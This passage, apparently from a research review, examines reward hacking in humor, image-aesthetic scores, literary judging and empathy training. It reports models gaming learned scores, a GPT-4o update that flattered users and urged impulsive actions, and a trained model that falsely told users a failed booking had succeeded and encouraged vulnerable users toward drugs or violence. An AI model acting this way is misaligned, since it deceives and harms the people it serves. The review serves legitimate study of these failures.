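Gaming can also happen in a widely used product without making any single answer obviously bad. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, but the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

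ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style, which unintentionally rewarded mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI's researchers checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same task without those words.

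The habit then spread beyond the personality being rewarded. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI attributes this kind of spread to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a goblin, so the model writes about goblins more often. Developers reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised training, and a model trained on those examples is even more likely to mention goblins. The supervised training data for GPT-5.5 contained many such examples. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics.

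OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before the company found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

The growth in creature words under the Nerdy instructions looks like gaming, because those words raised the score whether or not the answer needed them. OpenAI doesn't report whether people found those answers more playful, and a single mention of a goblin may well be charming. But a reward that scores each answer separately can't account for how many goblins a user has already seen that week. The spread to other conversations needs a different explanation, since this reward did not apply there. Learned habits can spread beyond the setting where training rewarded them, as Sanchez-Corcuera and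 colleagues also found with their puzzle-solving models.

### Scores that predict an audience well

Other work suggests that humor is easier to judge than these failures imply. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from the New Yorker caption contest. For each test cartoon, the model had to choose between a caption that voters had ranked in the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. Five experts on the contest, including its founder, Bob Mankoff, did the same for a sample of the cartoons.

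| Judge | Top ten against about 1,000th | 30s against 300s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Average expert | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The fine-tuned model ranks captions about as well as the experts do. Telling GPT-4o to judge as a New Yorker reader or editor had made little difference, so the model learned the voters' taste from their choices. A model can evidently learn what a crowd prefers on average even when agreement between individuals is low.

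Zhou and colleagues suggest using their model to train a caption writer, but they tested only ranking. Training would be a harder test, partly because captions written by one policy for one cartoon are often similar in quality. The 63% in the last column is therefore probably a better guide than the 84.7%. A policy can also write captions that no contestant would submit. Lange's reward model learned from the same contest, and the policies trained on it at higher learning rates wrote such captions.

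For SemEval-2026, a language-technology competition, Tikhonov and Ivanov had Claude and GPT-5 models write 50 candidate jokes per task, then picked the one that a model of audience preferences ranked highest. The preference model compares two jokes at a time on 17 features, such as wordplay and a clear punchline, and weighs the differences according to past human choices. Human voters placed their system first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

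The judge's accuracy depended heavily on how it reached its verdict. On three sets of human comparisons, the preference model picked the joke that people preferred in 83%, 64% and 77% of pairs. A language model asked directly which joke was better picked the preferred joke in only 32% to 41% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

The competition result shows that light selection with a learned humor score is compatible with good jokes. The selection was light because picking the best of 50 moves the output by at most 2.9 nats, and the language models that wrote the candidates weren't trained against the score. The result doesn't show how much the selection helped, because voters judged the whole system, including the strong models that wrote the jokes.

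Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, went further and trained on a judge's preferences, but gained nothing from it. They had larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, and Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, ranked them. A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to imitate the ten best jokes for each prompt. They trained this model further with two preference methods, DPO and an offline version of GRPO that learns from a fixed set of ranked jokes.

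The model's rating from the Llama judge was 1128 before preference training and 1124 after DPO. On this scale, a four-point gap means the higher-rated model wins 50.6% of comparisons. With a second judge, the rating rose slightly, from 1132 to 1138 after DPO. Neither difference was significant. The offline GRPO model did worse, with a rating of 1071 from the Llama judge.

Llama had also ranked the jokes for training, so even the score that training was meant to raise did not rise. HumorGen therefore shows a weak signal and no gaming. Ajayi and Mitra think imitating well-chosen jokes had already taught the policy most of what it could learn from the rankings. The fixed set of jokes may also have kept the policy from finding flaws in the judge, because no new jokes from the policy were scored during training.

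The judge's rankings may not have reflected human taste very well in the first place. On 60 pairs of good jokes, the judge matched the consensus of three human evaluators 58.3% of the time. Ajayi and Mitra call this well above chance, but 60 pairs are too few to establish that.

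## Beauty and literary quality

When an image model games a beauty score, people can often see the result at a glance. A generated tennis player may have an extra arm or an impossibly bent racket. Prose is harder to judge, because many readers enjoy stories that critics find hollow, and it isn't obvious whose judgment is the better measure of quality.

### How a picture gets a score

Most aesthetic predictors build on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give matching pictures and text embeddings that point in similar directions. One of the simplest predictors, Aesthetic Score, feeds only the picture's embedding into a small neural network that outputs a rating, so the rating doesn't depend on what the user asked for.

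HPS (Human Preference Score) does. Its developers fine-tuned CLIP on people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of picture $x$ and $g(p)$ is the embedding of prompt $p$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,p) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(p)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(p)\|}$$

Fine-tuning adjusts $f$ and $g$ to fit those choices, as with other reward models.

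A developer can train an image generator on such a score with reinforcement learning, much as with a language model. Because the predictor is a neural network, the developer can also calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and use this gradient to adjust the generator directly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an early method of this kind sometimes made pictures less varied and gave them visual patterns peculiar to the score. It also cites a suggestion that such methods are easier to game than reinforcement learning. That would make sense, because reinforcement learning can reward a flawed picture only if the generator happens to produce it, while a gradient can lead the generator toward one it has never made.

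Developers can optimize for a score without even changing the generator. Many generators turn random noise into a picture, so a program can search for the noise whose picture scores highest. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, warn that this search overfits to the score and often makes pictures less realistic. Their remedy resembles a KL penalty because it keeps the optimized noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. The penalty has to cover patterns as well as individual values. When the noise had the right spread of values but contained regular patterns, the open generator FLUX drew a visibly worse car.

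### Training for beauty and training for accuracy

Hong and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that train the same model on a softer target and a more checkable one. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an open image generator. HPS supplied the reward for beauty and general appeal. Two other rewards measured *consistency*, meaning whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. One came from an object detector, and the other from a language model that can read images and that its developers had fine-tuned for this judgment (the "match judge" below). It is easier to check whether a picture contains a handbag than whether it is beautiful. But both consistency rewards come from learned models that make mistakes, so consistency is not strictly checkable here.

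Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. When the researchers trained the smaller model on HPS, its HPS and Aesthetic Score rose while its consistency scores fell, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. When they trained it on either consistency reward, that reward rose while HPS, Aesthetic Score and a measure of image quality fell. PickScore, another model of people's preferences, did not rise steadily under any reward. Since PickScore and HPS both learned from people's choices between pictures, part of the gain in HPS was probably specific to HPS.

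Training on HPS produced pictures with striking backgrounds and oversaturated colors, while training on consistency produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle.

GPT-4o then graded pictures from each trained model on WISE, a benchmark that tests general knowledge. One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, and the picture should show mooncakes. These are the results for the larger model:

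| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .434 | .547 | .553 |
| HPS | .416 | .475 | .653 |
| Object detector | .445 | .517 | .544 |
| Match judge | .442 | .580 | .598 |
| HPS and object detector | .478 | .570 | .676 |
| HPS and artifact penalty | .426 | .661 | .582 |

HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but clearly less realistic. The object detector alone reduced realism less than half as much, and the match judge improved all three measures. This somewhat supports the idea that softer rewards do more damage.

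However, the support is weak. In the smaller model, all three rewards improved all three measures. Even in the larger model, the ranking of the rewards depends on how the measures are weighted. WISE gives consistency 70% of the total, so HPS lowered the overall score from .469 to .451 while the object detector left it unchanged. If the measures are weighted equally, HPS barely changes the average, at .515 against .511, and the object detector lowers it to .502, which puts HPS between the two consistency rewards.

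On another benchmark, two fine-tuned language models graded the smaller model's pictures for clarity, authenticity and beauty. Training on the match judge, which rewards accuracy, raised this grade from .406 to .435, while training on HPS, which rewards looks, raised it only to .424.

Hong and colleagues describe the fall in other scores as reward hacking, but some of it may be neglect. If a generator trained to include the right objects does include them but draws them less beautifully, the proxy and its target have both risen, while a different target, beauty, has fallen. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They trained a generator on CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its prompt and tracked three other scores.

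| Score | After 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT, which also measures the match | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP, a second preference score | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

ICT rose along with CLIP, which suggests that the pictures really matched their prompts better. This improvement came with almost no loss for the first 200 steps, but in the last 100, CLIP gained less than one percentage point while HP lost more than three. HP is the best of the four at predicting which picture people prefer, with 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for CLIP.

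Ba and colleagues think less accurate scores are easier to game. They also point out that the highest reachable score differs between prompts, while training usually aims at a single goal for all of them. Once a generator has made every real improvement it can to a picture of a plain gray wall, it can raise the score further only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

### The flaw that every reward missed

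Combining HPS with the object detector gave the larger model better results on all three WISE measures than either reward did alone. But the pictures were still oversaturated and still contained *artifacts*, visible errors such as duplicated limbs or a human body that merges into a bear's head. Artifacts appeared under every reward Hong and colleagues tried.

To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from one prompt. People had marked one picture in each pair as having artifacts and the other as having none. The table shows how often each score ranked the artifact-free picture higher.

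| Score | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Match judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Artifact penalty | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Existing scores fail on artifacts in different ways, though Hong and colleagues treat the problem as a blind spot that all the scores share. In this test, the softer scores made the more dangerous kind of error. The two consistency scores tied on more than 70% of pairs and were right about three-quarters of the time otherwise. A tie doesn't push the generator toward or away from artifacts. Aesthetic Score never tied, and it favored the flawed picture in 58% of pairs, so training on it could encourage artifacts. HPS did barely better than chance.

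The artifact penalty in the last row is the researchers' own addition. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and used its probabilities for the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

An automated search used about 200 example pictures to improve the wording of the question. One resulting version mentions irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. Adding this reward to HPS raised the larger model's realism from .475 to .661. Realism improved in every combination tested, with both sizes of model.

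Aesthetic grades fell whenever the rewards included HPS, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated color. If they are right, GPT-4o had been grading oversaturated images too highly, and the gold score shared a bias with the proxy. Only new human ratings could show whether they are right. People clearly see an artifact such as a bear-headed man as a mistake, so artifacts arise because the automated score fails to match human judgment. Oversaturation could have a different cause, since people who choose quickly between two pictures may really prefer the more vivid one.

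### GPT models and ornate nonsense

Language models can also overrate overdone prose. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera, The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeated the tests many times.

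The most extreme versions mean almost nothing. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and later mentions whispering photons. Heilig tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, and they consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. When he added nonsense to arguments that the models had to evaluate, it could push their verdicts up or down.

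The Star gives no scores, so the margin by which the nonsense won is unknown. The plain text is deliberately flat, and a human reader might also score it low. Ranking nonsense above dull prose is a less serious error than ranking it above good prose. Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, told AFP that he wasn't sure people are so very different.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had started to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and adapted the model to recognize the phrases. The Star's article includes no reply from the company. If he is right, the change addressed particular phrases but didn't fix the weakness, because GPT-5.4 still favored nonsense.

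In 2023, Herrera-Berg and colleagues found that GPT-4 and most of the other models they tested rated meaningless but impressive-sounding statements as more profound than human raters did.

Heilig tested judges but did not train a policy on their ratings. A policy would hardly ever write about whispering photons by chance, so this flaw has low exposure at first. Ornate phrasing is much more common, however, and if ratings rise a little with each far-fetched word, training could move a policy from plain prose to nonsense in small steps. A policy could not learn to exploit a flaw such as accepting a single punctuation mark as an answer in this gradual way.

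Other judges may not share the flaw. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared two candidate judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with two human annotators who agreed closely with each other. GPT-4o tended to score texts by language models above texts by people, while Claude's ratings were closer to the annotators'.

### Stories that readers enjoy and call kitsch

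Replacing the model with human readers removes the preference for nonsense but may introduce another problem. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that language models write kitsch because of how developers train them. It uses the philosopher Tomas Kulka's definition of kitsch. Kitsch depicts a subject that stirs emotions nearly everyone shares, makes it instantly recognizable through a competent and conventional style, and adds nothing to what the audience already associates with it.

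They argue that learning to predict text favors common phrases and feelings over unusual ones, and that training on human preferences then favors whatever most raters like.

One test of whether readers notice used ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o summarized the premise of each story, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. In one original, a drunken father screams his daughter's name in a playground while other parents hurry their children away. In GPT-4o's version, a father sits in a dark room with a bottle and his dead daughter's stuffed lion, and resolves to honor her memory by changing.

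In a pilot study with 60 people, readers called GPT-4o's story kitschier in 50.7% of votes, which is no better than chance. But they disagreed about what "kitsch" meant. In the main study, 101 new participants first picked one of four definitions and then each compared five pairs of stories without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o's story was named kitschier in 59.5% of votes and more enjoyable in 67%. The last two columns give the estimated chance that a reader enjoyed GPT-4o's story more, depending on which story the reader had called kitschier.

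| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | GPT-4o's story kitschier | Enjoyed GPT-4o's more, if human story kitschier | Enjoyed GPT-4o's more, if GPT-4o's kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The first two definitions match Kulka's criteria, and readers who chose them usually found GPT-4o's stories kitschier. Calling a story kitsch didn't put these readers off, and those who defined kitsch as easy to take in enjoyed GPT-4o's story more if they had called it the kitschier one. Readers who used the word to mean bad art applied it more often to the prizewinning human stories.

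The results come from only ten pairs of stories and one model that is now old. They also don't show that preference training made the stories kitschy, because the study didn't include a version of GPT-4o from before that training. Readers in the study might have found that version's stories just as sentimental.

Poetry has produced a similar dispute. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, ChatGPT imitated famous poets, including Shakespeare and Dickinson. According to Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025), non-expert readers couldn't tell the imitations from the poets' own work. Klinge and colleagues report that readers liked the imitations more, apparently because they were more straightforward. *GPT Poetry*, a critique of the same poems, finds almost no original or interesting phrases in them, except, arguably, in a Chaucer imitation about a greedy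 merchant.

### Whether the readers' ratings were gamed

One interpretation of these results is that the models gamed readers' enjoyment, which stood in for literary quality, by expressing familiar feelings in smooth sentences. The kitsch study would have made this easy because its participants took only 22 minutes on average to read about 5,000 words and answer all the questions, which left little time to think about a story or reread it. The literary scholar Andrew Dean, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, says that readers who prefer AI poems seem to be expressing frustration with writing "that does not yield to their attention". Some participants may have mistaken difficult human poems for incoherent machine output.

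The other reading is that people got what they like, and critics apply a different standard. If a developer wants readers to enjoy a story, then winning 67% of votes is a success, and nothing has been gamed. The kitsch study gives this reading some support, because many readers recognized the quality that critics object to and enjoyed the stories anyway. Someone fooled by a superficial effect would more likely lose interest after noticing it. The professional annotators in Motwani and colleagues' experiment preferred the trained model's stories, so experienced readers don't always reject what training produces.

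Part of this dispute depends on which target the developer chooses, and experiments can't settle that choice. But the two interpretations also predict different things about readers. If quick ratings are misleading, readers' preferences should change when they have more time. Researchers could ask the same people a month later which story they remember and which they would read again. They could also help readers through a difficult poem and then repeat the comparison. If many then switched to the human poem, their first ratings would have reflected how hard the poems were to read more than how good they were.

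Another test is whether readers still like a story after reading many similar ones. A grieving father who resolves to change may be moving the first time, but readers may feel differently by the tenth, as with the few jokes that early ChatGPT kept repeating. Each participant in the kitsch study read five of GPT-4o's stories, so comparing preferences in the first pair with those in the fifth would be an easy first step.

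The critics need testing as well. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites studies in which people rated identical articles as less meaningful and less trustworthy when the articles were labeled as machine-written. The critique of the ChatGPT poems compared them side by side with the originals, with the authorship known. If critics still agree that the human poems are better when they don't know who wrote which, they are responding to something in the text. If they no longer agree, their standard is a poor gold score.

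To connect any of this to training, researchers would have to give the same premises to a model before and after preference training. If the model had learned to game preferences, readers would prefer its post-training stories at first, but after a month would value them no more than the earlier ones, or even less. If readers still preferred the post-training stories, that would mean readers and critics want different things from a story.

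## Warmth, empathy and agreement

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly has more at stake than someone who enjoys a sentimental story, even if the critics are right about the story. They may rate a reply that clears them of blame above an honest one, and that reply may change how they treat the friend.

This risk comes with any target that consists of a person's own reaction, such as feeling comforted or understood. Suppose a person rates reply $y$ with a score $u(y, s)$, where $s$ is their state of mind after reading it. If reply $y_0$ leaves them in state $s_0$ and reply $y_1$ leaves them in state $s_1$, switching from the first reply to the second changes the rating by

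$$u(y_1, s_1) - u(y_0, s_0) = [u(y_1, s_0) - u(y_0, s_0)] + [u(y_1, s_1) - u(y_1, s_0)]$$

The first bracket is the gain from a better reply, with the person's state of mind held fixed. The second is the gain from changing that state of mind. Suppose someone who snapped at a friend rates a frank reply 5 out of 7. They would also rate a flattering reply 5 if their view of the quarrel stayed the same. But the flattering reply persuades them that they were right, so they rate it 6. The whole gain comes from the second bracket, but training uses only the fact that 6 is more than 5.

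A rule that grades a sum by comparing the answer with 824 has no state of mind, so the second bracket is always zero. The bracket is no longer zero if a person grades the sum by reading the working. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that training on any score creates an incentive to influence its source. It cites a study in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

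Developers can't simply forbid the second kind of gain, because comfort is supposed to change how someone feels, and good advice often changes what they believe. They can at least avoid crediting a reply for a mood it didn't cause. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support, points out that a reward based on the user's current state can overrate a poor reply to someone who already feels fine. It therefore also rewards the improvement after each reply. Measuring improvement still doesn't show whether it came from understanding or flattery.

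### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both how people rated AI responses and how the responses affected those people. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

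In one experiment, 804 people read an invented dispute and one AI reply to it, then answered as if they were the user. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, measured on scales from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Invented dispute | Real conflict |
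|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and similar harm from a single interaction.

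The half-point advantage in rated quality is modest, but a developer who trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologize. The two experiments compare two AIs, so part of the difference may come from the franker one persuading people that they were at fault. They also measure what people intended to do just after the conversation, which may differ from what they did later.

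### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

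OpenAI's offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In a small A/B trial, which compares a new model with the current one on real users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. It had to weigh the testers' concerns against the good results, and it decided to launch the update.

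Two days after the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt that night, then began rolling back the update, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B trial could not work as a gold score because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were largely the same reactions that the new reward had trained the model to produce. A model that had learned to please its users would do well on both the trial and the reward. The testers came closer to a gold score because they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

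It is less clear how much the thumbs signal contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no comparison run without the signal. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over a model's behavior even when A/B trials look good.

### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

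In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now a very old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users until those users' satisfaction stopped rising.

In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, a user wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good time and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it isolates how a model can get higher ratings by changing what the user does.

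The best-known result comes from conversations that resembled therapy. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or become violent, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users wanted harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the background implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the background didn't mark them as gullible.

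Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. That stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for New York.

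These results depend on users whom the researchers wrote to be exploitable. They show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small vulnerable group, but not how often training on real feedback would do so.

### Rewards for empathy

Later projects trained on empathy directly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empathy is hard to score partly because the same person may need reassurance at first and practical guidance later.

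*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project, used a simulated user's feelings as the reward. A language model plays a person with a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply it updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and the final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the conversation. The researchers call this reward verifiable because the simulator works out each change in explicit steps. But the score is still a language model's judgment, so empathy still can't be checked here.

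Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional support benchmark, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The model gave praise and replies labeled "deep empathy" much more often after training. The "deep empathy" category includes personal stories that agree with the user's view. The model still rarely gave advice.

The researchers concluded that the model had learned empathy without reward hacking. Their evidence is that higher scores did not simply come from longer replies, which rules out padding but not flattery. By default, the same language model played the users in both training and testing. A habit that won approval from the simulated users without helping a real person would therefore raise the benchmark score too.

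In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company NatureSelect did find gaming. They trained a 32-billion-parameter companion model with one reward for empathy and another for sounding human, and tried different judges for each.

| Judge | Accuracy on its test set | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, gives each reply a score | 98.0% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
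| Empathy, compares each reply with a reference answer | 93.3% | The reward rose steadily |
| Humanlikeness, sees only the reply | 90.8% | Replies sounded natural but ignored logic |
| Humanlikeness, sees the whole conversation | 89.5% | The only usable version |

In both pairs, the policy gamed the judge with the higher test accuracy. The two empathy figures aren't quite comparable, because the 93.3% counts only pairs that the judge got right in both orders. The humanlikeness result is more surprising, because testing the judges on known exploits was no better a guide than ordinary test questions. The judge that failed in training, which saw only the reply, caught 90.6% of a collection of strange replies that had fooled earlier judges. The judge that saw the conversation caught 31.3%.

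The empathy judge that scored single replies was trained on data in which the good answers were usually longer. Giving it a reference answer for comparison delayed the gaming from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000 but did not prevent it. The steadier judge reasoned in words before giving a verdict. The training run that used it also included the humanlikeness reward, which may have helped.

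Overlong replies are an example of the familiar length bias and can occur without any change in the user. A steady reward doesn't prove that the better judge was safe from gaming. The trained model succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, compared with none for the original model, but the conversations were graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also generated the data used to train the judge to recognize empathy.

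### A lower bar for everyone

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues looked for gaming that a check on length would miss. They noticed that 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained new copies of Qwen2.5-7B with such users making up 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of the total, and never showed the models what a user wanted.

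They then gave each model 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model judged 34% of those posters not at fault. After training without validation-seekers, this rate was 34% to 36%. It rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers.

To find out whether the models had become worse at recognizing fault, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

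$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of blameless posters the model clears, and $F$ is the share of at-fault posters it clears. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model treats the two groups more differently, and a lower $c$ means it clears people more readily. The second row below applies the paper's average trends to a user pool in which half want validation.

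| Model | $d'$ | $c$ | Blameless posters cleared | Posters at fault cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.07 | 61% | 34% |
| Half of training users want validation | 0.81 | −0.39 | 79% | 50% |

The trained model still distinguishes the two groups at least as well as before, but it now clears people in both more readily. Asking for honesty hardly helped. Among posters at fault, the rate at which the model cleared them rose by 11 points for those who asked to be told directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask.

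This differs from what Williams and colleagues found, probably because the policies had different information about their users. Here, a user's first message gave little clue to what they wanted, so the policy could raise its average reward only by becoming more lenient with everybody. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the policy treated users differently. It cleared at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was harder on posters at fault who had other goals. A product that remembers its users may therefore move from general leniency toward singling out particular users. This is an inference, but OpenAI did report that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

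Replacing the user's emotion score with a judge's rating as the reward reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The researchers had a language model rate whole conversations without seeing the user's goal or emotion score, using instructions that didn't mention agreement. Among posters who were at fault and asked for honesty, the gap between training with no validation-seekers and training with half validation-seekers was 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion reward. The judge could tell from the conversation how pleased the user was, and its ratings closely followed the emotion scores.

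Whether this counts as gaming depends on the target, as with stories that readers enjoy and critics dislike. It does if the target is support that serves the user's interests, because the reward rose partly through replies that don't serve them. Either way, the result weakens the idea that an empathy reward is bound to go wrong, since the effect didn't appear when no user wanted validation. The evidence comes mainly from one small policy and one family of simulated users. Language models labeled the replies, though they agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 150.

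### What sycophancy tests miss

Standard tests would have missed most of this. Zhang, Xie and colleagues' Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original model on SycophancyEval, which checks whether a model gives way to a user's stated opinion or to pressure. Scores on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, didn't vary consistently with the share of validation-seekers. A measure of how often a model validates users didn't rise either, because it also counts warm replies that tell the poster they were at fault.

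Williams and colleagues had the same trouble. Their most harmful models often scored about the same as before on sycophancy and toxicity tests, and the model that targeted only 2% of users showed no difference. Adding safety data to training improved the scores but didn't make the therapy conversations much safer. Behavior that only a few users trigger will hardly change a score averaged over ordinary users.

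Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for people who are and aren't at fault, and adding a request for honesty. On this test, five of six usable empathy models released by other groups cleared more of the posters who were at fault than the models they were built from did. Kardia-R1 cleared 64% of them, compared with 30% for its original model. The released models differ from their originals in data and training method as well as in reward, so this comparison can't identify the cause. The researchers registered a prediction in advance for two of these models, and it held for only one.

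### Warmer models made more mistakes

Models can become less truthful even when they aren't rewarded for users' reactions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly: GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Qwen and a Mistral. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a caring, friendly tone while keeping every fact, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies.

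The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised these rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. In an example from the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a user asks whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. The warm Llama model's reply expresses gladness that they asked and states that many products can contain it.

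The warm models' error rate exceeded the originals' by even more when users mentioned being sad (11.9 points) or suggested a wrong answer (11 points). Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, and it narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

Several control experiments point to warmth as the cause:

- Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on one of them.
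- They refused harmful requests about as often as before.
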